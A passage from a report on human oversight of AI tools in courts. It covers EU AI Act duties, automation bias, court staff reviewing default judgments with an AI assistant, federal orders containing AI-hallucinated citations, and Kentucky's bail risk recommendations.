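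Courts will at least have to plan their oversight. A note from the Council of the European Union (2024) lists bodies governed by public law among the deployers that must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. Under Article 27, this assessment must describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight. A court could use that description to specify who checks what, although a general statement such as "a judge reviews every output" might also meet the requirement.

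If the court in the bail example were in the EU and its software were high-risk, everyone could arguably comply with Articles 14 and 26 while the man stayed in jail. The vendor could have built a system that adds up correctly, and the judge could have been free to override it. The court must ensure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative. A criminal record is relevant, and one misread entry does not make the data unrepresentative. The software has not malfunctioned either, because it correctly calculated the score from a false answer. To find the error, someone would have to compare completed assessments with the original records. Neither article explicitly requires that, although EU data protection law separately requires personal data to be accurate.

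### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies to courts yet. The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law in July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A system that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the Act. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A court buying software today therefore has no official standard for judging whether the vendor has made effective oversight possible.

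The Omnibus also weakened a general training duty on providers and deployers. They previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. This change should matter little to courts, because the requirement to give overseers the necessary training is separate.

### Who could oversee a court's software

The Act's word "deployer" covers any body that uses a system under its own authority. In a court this could be the court itself, a judicial council or the ministry of justice that runs the computers. Whichever it is, the deployer has to name people, because an administration as such is not a natural person. Three candidates stand out, and each lacks something:

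| Ability | Judge who uses the tool | Court president | Technical officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot anomalies | Sees only their own cases | Can see figures for the whole court | Can see logs and faults, but may miss legal errors |
| Interpret an output | Yes, with the case file | Only after reading a colleague's file | Knows what the score measures, but not what the case requires |
| Reject an output in a case | Yes | Not in a colleague's case | No |
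| Stop the system | Can stop using it personally | Yes, if the deployer gives them the power | Yes, if someone authorises it |

Only the judge can reject an output in a pending case, because anyone else who did so would be interfering with the decision. But a judge is badly placed to notice a pattern of faults. Suppose a fault spoils one output in 200, and a judge sees 400 outputs a year and notices a quarter of the spoiled ones. The judge will notice one every two years on average. The chance of noticing at least two in the same year, which might make the judge suspect a pattern, is about 9%. If 20 such judges report what they notice to one person, that person will receive about ten reports a year.

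A court may still be tempted to appoint only its judges, because they already see the outputs and appointing them costs nothing. Banks concludes in an article that the task is too big for judges alone. The judges Banks has in mind review each output and decide whether to override it, disregard it or defer to it.

Judges' responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases all lend her conclusion some support when compared with the text of Article 14. A judge is responsible to the parties in the case. Spending an hour finding out why a score looks odd might help defendants in other courtrooms, but it delays the people waiting in this one. Judges are skilled at testing evidence, which should help them read a summary sceptically, but legal training does not teach them to detect that a tool has become less accurate over the past year. A judge with a backlog also has a motive to trust anything that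 saves time.

One bias, listed among the article's keywords, is selective adherence, the tendency to follow a system's advice when it matches what one already believes about a group of people and to discount it otherwise. A judge who accepts high scores for foreign defendants but overrides them for local ones would appear to be an active overseer, and the override rate might look healthy, but the judge would be adding an unfairness that the tool did not have.

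Judges may also oversee the same tool in different ways, a difficulty raised in the plan for Banks's doctoral project, published by AlgoSoc. One judge might decide that the scores are unreliable for teenagers and stop using them while a colleague continues to. Both would be acting within Article 14, but a teenager's chance of release would depend on which judge heard the case. The court could investigate the scores itself and give both judges the same conclusion.

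Banks proposes a different way of involving judges, which she argues would satisfy the Act and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably than leaving oversight to the judge in the loop. There is good reason to keep judges involved in some form. A technical officer may discover that the software leaves 5% of documents out of its summaries, but a judge is needed to recognize that the missing documents are mostly medical reports and that these often decide the case. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) proposes giving oversight to dedicated bodies because judges may lack full control over the system.

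Her conclusion about judges who oversee a system alone is hard to dispute for a large court. But a small court with two judges and a clerk may have nobody else to appoint, so the same person will probably have to both decide cases and oversee the software.

### Holding both positions

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* distinguishes being in the loop from being on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. If someone is in the loop, the process cannot produce a decision until they act. If someone is on the loop, the process runs without them, but they can redirect it. One person can be in both positions at the same time. For example, the driver of a partly automated car might be in the loop for changes of route, which need the driver's approval, and on the loop for the automatic steering, which the driver can take over.

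A bail ruling requires a judge, but the scoring software produces scores whether or not the judge approves of them. At most, the judge might be able to turn the software off. Overriding one score does not do that, and the software will calculate the next score in the same way.

The paper argues that oversight always belongs to the person on the loop. The Act is less strict. It requires that an overseer be able to disregard an output "in any particular situation", and its warning about automation bias applies in particular to systems that make recommendations for human decisions. Both provisions seem to cover someone like the bail judge. The paper does not set out to interpret the Act's terms, so it does not establish that a judge in the loop cannot legally be an overseer. The more plausible reading of the Act is that overriding outputs is one part of oversight, and that someone must also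 monitor the system.

Having the judge who uses a tool also oversee it has some advantages, because a person who uses a system every day knows it well, but it also creates a conflict of interest. A judge who discovers in March that the tool has exaggerated risk since January also learns that some of their own detention orders may be wrong. Reporting the fault invites appeals against those orders. An overseer who had signed none of them would find the fault easier to report.

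The paper therefore treats the double role as a design problem that an organisation should address by changing its arrangements and software, not only by acknowledging the conflict. It suggests adding layers of oversight, so that other people review patterns across cases and check compliance with the law. A person on the loop does not have to watch in real time. They can review the logs every week, or set limits on the system in advance and revise them with experience. A judge who helped to set those limits would be overseeing the tool without approving each output.

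The other change is to design the software to expose disagreement between the person's judgment and an independent benchmark. For example, it could ask the judge for a provisional view before displaying the score, then point out any difference. This is fairly easy to do, but choosing the benchmark is delicate in a court. If the software showed a judge that most colleagues would have released the defendant, it might replace automation bias with pressure to conform. According to the paper, neither change removes the tension.

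### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 is apparently the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. This is the only psychological bias in the Act, although overseers are likely to have others. Laux and Ruschemeier found little explanation for this in the legislative history. The wording was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. A European Parliament opinion gave more explanation, citing experiments and warning that people might trust AI more than their own judgment and lose opportunities to practise their skills. The final text omits this explanation.

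The Act relies on people to catch problems its other safeguards miss, and a person who trusts the system too much will not catch them. But Laux and Ruschemeier object that the law puts the duty in the wrong place. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer. Its causes include the individual's motivation and the way an organisation works, as well as the system's design. A vendor can print a warning beside every score, but it cannot give a judge with 36 bail hearings in a morning more time to read the files. The court can, and Article 26 requires it to support its overseers, though it does not mention automation bias.

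They also question whether awareness is the right target, since a judge can understand automation bias and still be subject to it. The Act does not directly forbid systems that make people rely on them too much, nor does it treat a design that encourages such reliance as a reason to class a system as high-risk.

Proving the bias would be difficult in any case. To show that a judge relied too heavily on a score, a regulator would need to know the right decision, or at least what the judge would have decided without the score. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the correct, unbiased outcome to be difficult or impossible to identify for many decisions. Identifying it is especially hard in court, because nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, and people can reasonably disagree about the right sentence.

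They suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. This is sensible because standards are easier to update than legislation, but there is little research on judges. A standard based mainly on studies of pilots and radiologists might not suit a judge who hears from two opposing lawyers before deciding.

They also ask whether the law should regulate automation bias directly. A court could try this on a small scale by testing its judges with invented case files, some with planted errors in the score or summary, and counting how many errors they caught. AlgoSoc points out that courts can hardly experiment when real people's liberty is at stake, and invented files would avoid that problem. The judges would know they were being tested and would probably be more alert than usual, so the test would overstate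 how well they catch errors in real cases. If they still missed most of the errors, the court would have evidence that their oversight was unreliable, which it could not get from judges declaring that they are aware of automation bias.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but not the opposite problem of ignoring that output. The Pennsylvania judges who ignored their sentencing tool would easily have met a duty to stay aware of automation bias.

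### What an administration may ask of an independent judge

When a court administration makes a judge an overseer, it risks interfering with the judge's independence, because judges are supposed to be free from instructions about how they decide. The risk is greatest where the administration is a ministry, because the government is then assigning duties to people who hear cases against it. Assignment by the court president or a judicial council would be safer.

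The Act leaves most of this to other law, and its duties on deployers apply alongside their other obligations under EU and national law. Article 74(8) says that market surveillance must not affect judicial independence or interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. A regulator could therefore ask whether the administration had trained its overseers, but it could hardly question a judge about why they followed a particular score. Carnat considers it difficult to translate principles such as judicial independence into concrete steps for developing and using AI. Four instructions that an administration might want to give illustrate the difficulty.

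Whether judges are told to log their overrides or the software records them automatically, the court's administration can use the totals to find out where the tool performs badly. But if it ranks judges by how often they depart from the tool, or brings up the figures when a judge seeks promotion, it puts pressure on their decisions. In a court with one bail judge, even the totals show how often that judge overrides the tool.

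The form can also pressure judges to agree with the software, because only overrides take extra time. If a judge must spend two minutes explaining each override and overrides nine scores in a session of 36 hearings, the explanations take 18 minutes, longer than three five-minute hearings. An administration that only wanted information could avoid this by asking for a short reason in every case, whether or not the judge followed the score, or in a random sample of cases. At the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to depart from some recommendations. Courts should certainly not copy this rule, because a judge who needs permission to disagree is no longer deciding independently.

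An instruction to report malfunctions is easier to defend. The deployer has to pass on risks and serious incidents, and it may not learn of them unless judges report them. A report that the software listed another man's convictions describes a software error without revealing how the judge will rule. But a report that a summary left out the decisive document would reveal, before the ruling, which document the judge considers decisive. The judge might prefer to wait until after the ruling, but the deployer must report a serious incident immediately once it has identified one. A separate channel that kept the name of the case from the administration would reduce the problem, although someone would eventually need the file to investigate.

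The administration may be obliged to tell judges to stop using a tool, since Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend a system that presents a risk. Withdrawing the tool from everyone because of a documented fault interferes very little with judging, because judges can still decide every case, as they can when the criminal-history database is down. But withdrawing it only from a judge whose rulings the administration dislikes would be a sanction.

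An instruction to use the tool is harder to justify than an instruction not to use it. Entcheva and Mazilescu (2024) write that national judicial authorities remain free to opt for or against AI. That freedom belongs to the authorities, so it does not settle whether an individual judge may refuse a tool that the court has adopted. But if the court has made the judge an overseer, under Article 14 the judge should be able to decide not to use the system in any particular situation. An administration that ordered its judges to consult the score in every case would have trouble claiming that it had also given them the authority to oversee the system.

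## Court staff who enter data, check and draft

A court that makes its judges responsible for overseeing software still depends on the people who prepare what the judges read. These people have three roles that rules on human oversight tend to overlook. Someone who supplies inputs is responsible for ensuring that the facts the software uses are true. Pretrial and probation officers usually do this when they interview defendants, code their records and complete the form. A checker, often a court attorney or clerk, looks for problems in a file before a judge relies on it. A drafter, usually a law clerk or an intern, writes text that the judge may adopt.

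### Answers that need judgment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) should be one of the easier instruments to complete, because it has only nine factors and needs no interview. Even so, an officer may have to interpret the record before answering. The examples in this table are illustrations:

| Answer | What the officer may have to decide | Who could show that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Almost nothing | The defendant |
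| Current charge is violent | Whether an unusual offence counts as violent | Either lawyer, from the charge |
| Another charge was pending | Whether an old case is still open if the database shows no outcome | The court that had the case |
| Earlier convictions | Whether an entry is a conviction or only a charge, and how to classify an offence from another state | Anyone who opens the old file |
| Missed court dates | Whether the defendant failed to appear or the court had moved the hearing | The defendant, with proof, or that court's clerk |
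| Earlier sentences to incarceration | Whether time in jail was a sentence or detention before trial | Anyone who opens the sentencing order |

People in the courtroom can spot a mistake in the first two rows, but checking the other rows requires a document that is probably in another building. Even if the defendant knows that the court dropped a charge and the judge believes him, the score stays the same until someone with access to the form enters a new answer. That person is normally the officer, who may have finished with the case by then.

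Tools that use an interview leave even less of a record to check. COMPAS, the tool used in Eric Loomis's case, relies partly on an interview. If a defendant tells the officer that he works "when there is work", the officer has to pick an answer from the form, and no court file will later show whether it was the right one. The Wisconsin Supreme Court expected Loomis to check the answers in his report. A defendant can reasonably be expected to check a list of arrests, but will find it harder to check an officer's interpretation of something he said weeks earlier. That would be easier if the officer also wrote down his exact words.

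A court could find out which questions need the most judgment by having two officers complete the form separately for the same defendants. If the officers often disagree on a question, its instructions are probably unclear, and the score depends partly on which officer completed the form.

### Four minutes per file

The best evidence on court staff as checkers comes from debt collection lawsuits. If a defendant does not respond, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which means winning without a trial. Nobody argues the other side, so court staff may be the only people who could notice a defective claim.

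The Superior Court of Los Angeles sends as many as 30,000 of these requests a year to its staff for manual review. Defendants respond in only 6% of its debt collection cases. Research attorneys, who are lawyers employed by the court, spend about four minutes on each request and must verify more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them. In 4% of the cases, a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented judgment altogether. In 10%, the court should have reduced the sum, and in 32% the plaintiff should have had to amend the papers first. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court may grant over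 a thousand erroneous judgments a year in debt-buyer cases.

Three law students read each file separately, and the audit treated the majority answer as correct. The students took 14 minutes per file on average and did not always agree, so the audit compares the court's work with a slower reading that may itself contain mistakes.

In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none for failing the requirements audited, although six had a defect that should have prevented judgment. If its reviewers caught even half of such defects, the chance of missing all six would be 1 in 64. They could have missed them because they lacked time or because their role was not defined. An attorney with four minutes may try only to confirm that the right documents are in the file, while the judge who signs the judgment assumes that the attorney has read them.

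Some checkers also lack the power to act on what they find. In US federal courts, the rules require the clerk to enter a default judgment in certain circumstances, so the clerk can check the arithmetic but can't hold back a doubtful case. The Judicial Conference of the United States (2026), which makes policy for those courts, reported in March that its rules committee had approved for publication a proposal to change "must" to "may". The change would let the clerk hold back a doubtful case, but it would not make finding defects the clerk's job.

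### An assistant for the checkers

Worledge and colleagues then built software to help with the review. Judges and research attorneys from the Los Angeles court helped them turn the law into a list of requirements, with instructions for checking each one, and revised the list over several rounds.

For each requirement, the Default Assistant retrieves the pages most likely to matter and uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to extract the relevant quotes and tables. A program then looks for these passages in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and writes an explanation that cites the remaining passages, and the user can open each cited page. The designers chose this approach because earlier research suggested that people rely too much on a model's account of its own reasoning, but less so when they can check the evidence.

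They tested the assistant on 66 law students. A research attorney who specialises in these reviews helped design the 80-minute training. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and chance decided which students had the assistant. It raised accuracy on the average requirement by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time by about a quarter, but the benefits differed by task:

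| Requirement | Accuracy without the assistant | Accuracy with it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Everyone who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
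| Sum requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |

Only the accuracy gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. Those tasks involve searching many pages for a particular fact, and checking a highlighted date is quicker than finding it. Tracing who sold the debt to whom takes more reasoning, and the gain there could be due to chance.

The last row understates how much the students' results changed. Without the assistant, they caught about 11 of 18 mismatches between the sum requested and the complaint, and with it they caught 17. They also rejected a few more sound requests, so their overall accuracy barely changed. A debtor facing an inflated judgment would care much more about the first change than the second. However, Worledge and colleagues warn that the small number of defects makes such comparisons unreliable. For defects that should have prevented judgment,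 the number caught rose only from 8 of 11 to 9 of 11.

The students' contribution is less clear. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. Students who used it were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of them, but only by one to three points, which could be chance. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that students without the assistant had judged correctly.

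Unaided students rejected 73% of the files with a defect that should have prevented judgment, while the court had rejected none of the six in its sample. The students had more than twice as much time and an explicit checklist, which the court does not normally use. A checklist costs almost nothing, so the court could try one before it buys any software. But the unaided students also wrongly rejected 18% of the files without such a defect, and using the assistant halved that figure.

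Court attorneys may use the assistant differently, since they have reviewed hundreds of these files and know what to look for. They might also come to trust it too much after months of good recommendations, but a four-hour study was too short to show this. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court.

### An intern, a clerk and two federal orders

Staff who check documents start from what somebody else filed, but staff who draft can add facts and cases that were never in the file. Two US federal courts did not notice such additions until lawyers complained.

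On 30 June 2025 the chambers of Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion refusing to dismiss an investor lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. According to a letter to the judge from Senator Charles Grassley (2025), the company's lawyers found that the opinion contained quotes the defendants denied making, quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited, and misstated case outcomes. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. He withdrew the opinion. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that the corrected version, issued in late August, reached the same result.

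On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted four phrases that are not in the law, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together public information from the case for a first draft.

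Both judges said, in nearly the same words, that every draft normally goes through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose findings law clerks verify. Both said that an early draft had reached the public docket without this review. Neither explained who had put it there or whether he had read it first, though the judge's own reading should have been one of the levels of review.

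Each judge accepted responsibility for the accuracy of his orders and took unspecified action over his staff member's conduct. Neals attributed the release to "human error", and Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight".

Wingate's chambers missed another error when they replaced the order. The state's lawyers had reported problems within two days, and the court issued a corrected version. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the corrected version still cited a nonexistent case, and that the news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025. Arrington (2026) identifies the cited case in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* as *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Wingate's letter about the affair, written three months later, does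 not mention this citation. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out his later injunction against the law and ordered the lawsuit reassigned to another judge.

Whoever corrected the order may have made the easy mistake of treating the state's list of errors as complete. The opposing lawyers had no duty to check every citation for the court.

### Rules for chambers

The federal courts had no national guidance on staff use of AI when they issued these two orders, or at least none as specific as the interim guidance they received on 31 July 2025. That guidance, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes in a letter to Grassley, recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces and warns against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. It also encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use approved tools.

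Under the guidance, both the people who use AI and those who approve its use are accountable for all work done with it. If a judge lets a clerk use Perplexity, both are accountable for the draft. That is fair, but it does not determine which of them looks up the citations. The clerk may do it because the guidance calls for users to verify the output, or may leave it to the judge who approved the tool.

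Neals and Wingate also changed their own rules. Neals had banned generative AI from research and drafting, but only orally, so he put the ban in writing and strengthened his review process. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it, and staff must attach a printed copy of every cited case to the final draft.

Wingate's rule requires a second reading, but the only evidence it requires is printed copies of the cases. It would have exposed the *Cousins* citation, because nobody could have printed a case that does not exist, but it would not necessarily have caught the other errors. The second clerk would have found the invented plaintiffs only by comparing the order with the list of parties, and the false quotations only by opening the state law.

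Neals's ban has a different weakness, which is that staff may not follow it. His intern had already broken an unwritten ban and the law school's policy. When a drafter hides their use of AI, the reviewer also has one less reason to look for invented cases. Harsh penalties could make concealment more likely. In a survey of federal judges, one judge wrote that citing hallucinated cases was a "terminable offense" in their chambers. That should make clerks more careful, but it also gives a clerk who finds a fake case late a reason to keep quiet.

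*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey sent to a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025, four months after the interim guidance. Only 112 responded, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to do so. Of the 108 who answered the question about staff use, 33% permitted AI in chambers, 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it and 24% had no official policy. Several did not know whether their staff used it.

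State courts have taken a different approach. Indiana Court Times (2026) reports that the state's model policy warns judges against banning AI completely, because ordinary programs such as Microsoft Office now contain it. Neals likewise exempts research tools with AI built in. According to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*, New York requires initial training for all judges and staff, and lets judges and supervisors prohibit particular products.

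The Judicial Council of California's *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025) outlines a model policy that covers court staff for any use of generative AI but covers judges only outside their work of deciding cases. The policy therefore applies when a research attorney uses AI to write a paragraph of a ruling, but not when the judge does. This protects judicial independence, but it leaves attorneys without a rule in the policy for checking AI-written passages they receive from a judge.

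### When each checker counts on the other

People may check less carefully if they know that someone else will check too, so two checkers may not be safer than one.

Suppose a clerk working alone finds 80% of the errors in a draft. Two equally careful clerks working separately would both miss only 4% of the errors, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But if each relaxes because of the other and finds only 50%, together they miss 25%, more than the 20% that one careful clerk would miss.

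More generally, if a lone checker finds a share c of the errors and each of two checkers finds a share d, the pair finds 1 − (1 − d)². The pair does worse than the lone checker whenever

d < 1 − √(1 − c).

If a lone checker finds 80% of errors, adding a second person makes things worse only if both relax so much that each finds less than about 55%. In a busy chambers this could happen without anyone being especially lazy. The drafter leaves the citations for the reviewer, who assumes that the drafter has read the cases and checks only the style. The judge then sees that two people have worked on the draft and concentrates on the result.

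Citation software can add to the problem if the clerks trust it and the judge trusts the clerks. A draft then appears to get three levels of review, but only the software checks it, and it may not check for invented plaintiffs.

Two careful checkers can also miss the same things. Suppose half of the errors are easy to find and half are hard, and each checker finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. One checker finds half of all the errors. Two who work separately find 99% of the easy ones but only 19% of the hard ones, or 59% overall, while the simple formula gives 75%. The false conviction in the bail example is hard to find from the report alone. Adding more readers of the report would help very little, but someone who opened the old court file would find the error easily.

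### Separate checks, on record

There is still a strong case for layered review if the checks are independent and leave a record. To be independent, the second checker should reach a view before seeing the first one's notes, and preferably use a different source. For example, one clerk could check the cases while another compares the names and quotations with the court file. The three students who read each Los Angeles file worked separately, so their disagreements were visible, and a majority could outvote one student's mistake.

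A record shows who checked what. A note such as "reviewed by second clerk" is of little use because the clerk could have written it after a quick glance. "Compared all parties with the docket" is better because it specifies the check, so the judge can see that nobody has yet checked the quotations. A specific note also makes staff less likely to assume that someone else has done the work.

Records of independent checks can help a court estimate how many errors both checkers missed. Suppose one clerk finds 12 errors in a batch of drafts and another finds 10, with 8 errors found by both. The second clerk found 8 of the first clerk's 12, or two-thirds. If the second clerk also found two-thirds of all the errors, there were about 15 in total. The two clerks found 14 different errors between them, so they probably missed one. If they had found only 4 of the same errors, the same reasoning would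 give a total of 30, and they would have missed 12.

The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for both clerks to find, because both will tend to catch the same easy ones. It is meaningless if the second clerk has seen the first one's list. A court that keeps only the final corrected draft can't make even this rough estimate.

Time is the main objection. At four minutes each, 30,000 default judgment requests take 2,000 hours a year. At the 14 minutes the students took for the audit, reading every file once would take about 7,000 hours, and a second independent reading would double that. The court could instead have two people separately read a random sample of 300 files, which would take about 140 hours. If 4% of files have a defect that should prevent judgment, the sample would contain about 12 such files, too few to measure the court's error rate precisely but enough to show whether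 reviewers miss nearly all of them.

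## The judge as the person who answers for the outcome

A judge is answerable for a decision if someone can demand an explanation and impose a consequence when the explanation is poor. Courts rely on this when they reassure the public that a judge signs every order, whatever the software recommends. The signature shows whose decision it was, but the consequences the judge risks by signing depend on who asks for the explanation, and some of the people with the most reason to ask can do very little if it is poor.

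### What a judge can lose

Judges most commonly answer for their decisions through reversal on appeal. A higher court reads the order and the reasons, and replaces the order if it was wrong. Reversal mainly affects the order, since the judge may lose some reputation but keeps the job and pays nothing.

A disciplinary body can reprimand or suspend a judge for misconduct, such as taking bribes, insulting litigants or neglecting the work. A wrong ruling is normally not misconduct, because judges who feared punishment for their rulings would not be independent. US federal law lets a chief judge dismiss a misconduct complaint that challenges the merits of a ruling. A judge who believed a misleading score after studying it carefully is therefore unlikely to be disciplined. The risk is greater for a judge who signed 200 drafts without reading them, but the neglect would have to be proved.

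Where judges are elected, as in many US states, a judge whom the public blames for a decision can lose an election. Voters seldom read a judge's reasons, and most of the mistakes they hear about are decisions to release someone, so this kind of blame pushes judges towards detention.

Judges in the United States can rarely be held liable for damages. In 1971 an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter, without holding a hearing or appointing a lawyer for the girl. She later sued him, and the US Supreme Court held in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) that he was immune. The usual justification is that judges who had to defend themselves against every disappointed litigant would rule to avoid lawsuits. But immunity covers only judicial acts. In *Forrester v. White* (1988) the Court let a probation officer sue the judge who had fired her, because firing staff is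 an administrative act. For the same reason, a judge might have less protection when choosing or monitoring the court's software than when relying on it in a ruling.

Crootof and colleagues say the accountability role exists to allocate "liability or censure". Immunity protects American judges from most liability but not from censure. Someone harmed by a bad score may then have nobody to sue. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the mother of a murdered man sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) because a New Jersey court that used the tool had released the man later accused of the killing. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her claim because the PSA is not a product under the state's product liability law. Judicial immunity would also have prevented her from recovering damages from the judge.

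### An idea from the cockpit

Much of the worry about humans who take the blame for machines comes from aviation. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human, who had only limited control over what it did. A "liability sponge" only takes the blame, without protecting the technology.

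One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The nose was by then so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose is the correct response to a stall, but each time a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

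American news reports concentrated on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control", a phrase from the official French report. A CNN story mentioned further down that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish traces the pattern partly to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed, and US regulations make the pilot "directly responsible" for the aircraft.

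The bail example is similar. The software added up the points correctly, so it worked as specified. The law gives the judge the final decision, and the vendor can point to that if the detention turns out to be a mistake.

The comparison is weaker on control. A pilot cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air to look something up, whereas a judge can adjourn, ask for the old court file or release the man on conditions. The autopilot flies most of the route, but the judge makes every ruling. When the Dane County judge ruled without seeing the tool's recommendation, the ruling matched it most of the time. Elish's idea concerns misplaced blame. A judge who had the power and time to check a doubtful entry but did not do so deserves some of the blame. Blaming the judge is misplaced if the vendor kept the weights secret, or if the court allowed five minutes for a hearing and gave the judge no access to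 the records.

Whether the human operator takes the blame also depends on how soon the public learns of the accident. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form straight after a highly publicised event, and gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. In the mid-1980s this computerised radiation machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The public learned of them almost two years after the first, by which time investigators had already blamed the manufacturer rather than the technicians. If judges do become crumple zones, it will mostly be for releasing people. A wrongful detention is even less visible than the overdoses were, but a murder by a released defendant makes the news the same day, with the judge's name attached, before anyone has examined the software.

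Elish's evidence concerns public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. This makes it more relevant to judges, who have little to fear except blame, though it can't establish how often they are blamed. In court, Elish's description may fit junior staff better, because they have less control than the judge and no public platform to defend themselves. When Judge Neals withdrew an opinion that contained invented quotations, he accepted responsibility for it, but his letter also described what an intern had done.

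### Kentucky gives its judges a recommendation

Blame can also move from the judge to the tool. A judge who releases someone on the tool's recommendation can say afterwards that they followed official advice. The best evidence on whether this protection from blame affects judges' decisions comes from Kentucky.

The state has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. By 2011, a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, added up points on a checklist, and telephoned a judge within 24 hours of the person's arrival in jail. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), but not the score itself. The judge decided within a few minutes.

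In June 2011, a law known as House Bill 463 made the risk level a compulsory part of these calls. It also recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

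The state recommended lenient bail for scores below 14, which covered the low- and moderate-risk cases, about 90% of the total. Judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases, and to match that, the state would have had to set the threshold at 4. The predictions were the same for either threshold, so the choice was a policy decision about how many people should have to pay for their release.

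Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, was the first to study the results, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. Both changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) likewise reports that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

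Albright, by contrast, found a large effect on a different outcome, the use of lenient bail. It rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk cases, or about 13.5 points across all cases. Many of those defendants would have paid money bail and gone home anyway. If 70% of them would have done so, the share released would have risen by only about four points. Judges can therefore follow a recommendation much more often without releasing many more people.

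### Separating the advice from the score

Most courts introduce a score and a recommendation together, so researchers can't tell which of them changed the judges' behaviour. Kentucky's judges already had access to the risk levels, and the scoring method didn't change from March 2011 to June 2013. Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions from that period. Under the same law, police also had to issue citations instead of making arrests for some minor offences, so Albright left those offences out.

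The simplest comparison uses high-risk defendants as a control group, because they never received a recommendation. Their rate of lenient bail hardly changed, while the rate for everyone else rose by those 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about half.

A second comparison is between defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is almost the same risk as someone with 14, but after the reform only the first had a recommendation for lenient bail. Being just below the line then raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. Before the reform, the gap was already 6.5 percentage points, when the only differences at the line were the label the judge heard and a jump in the share of defendants with a felony record. Subtracting that leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Defendants with 14 points got lenient bail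 16% of the time, so this is an increase of nearly 40%.

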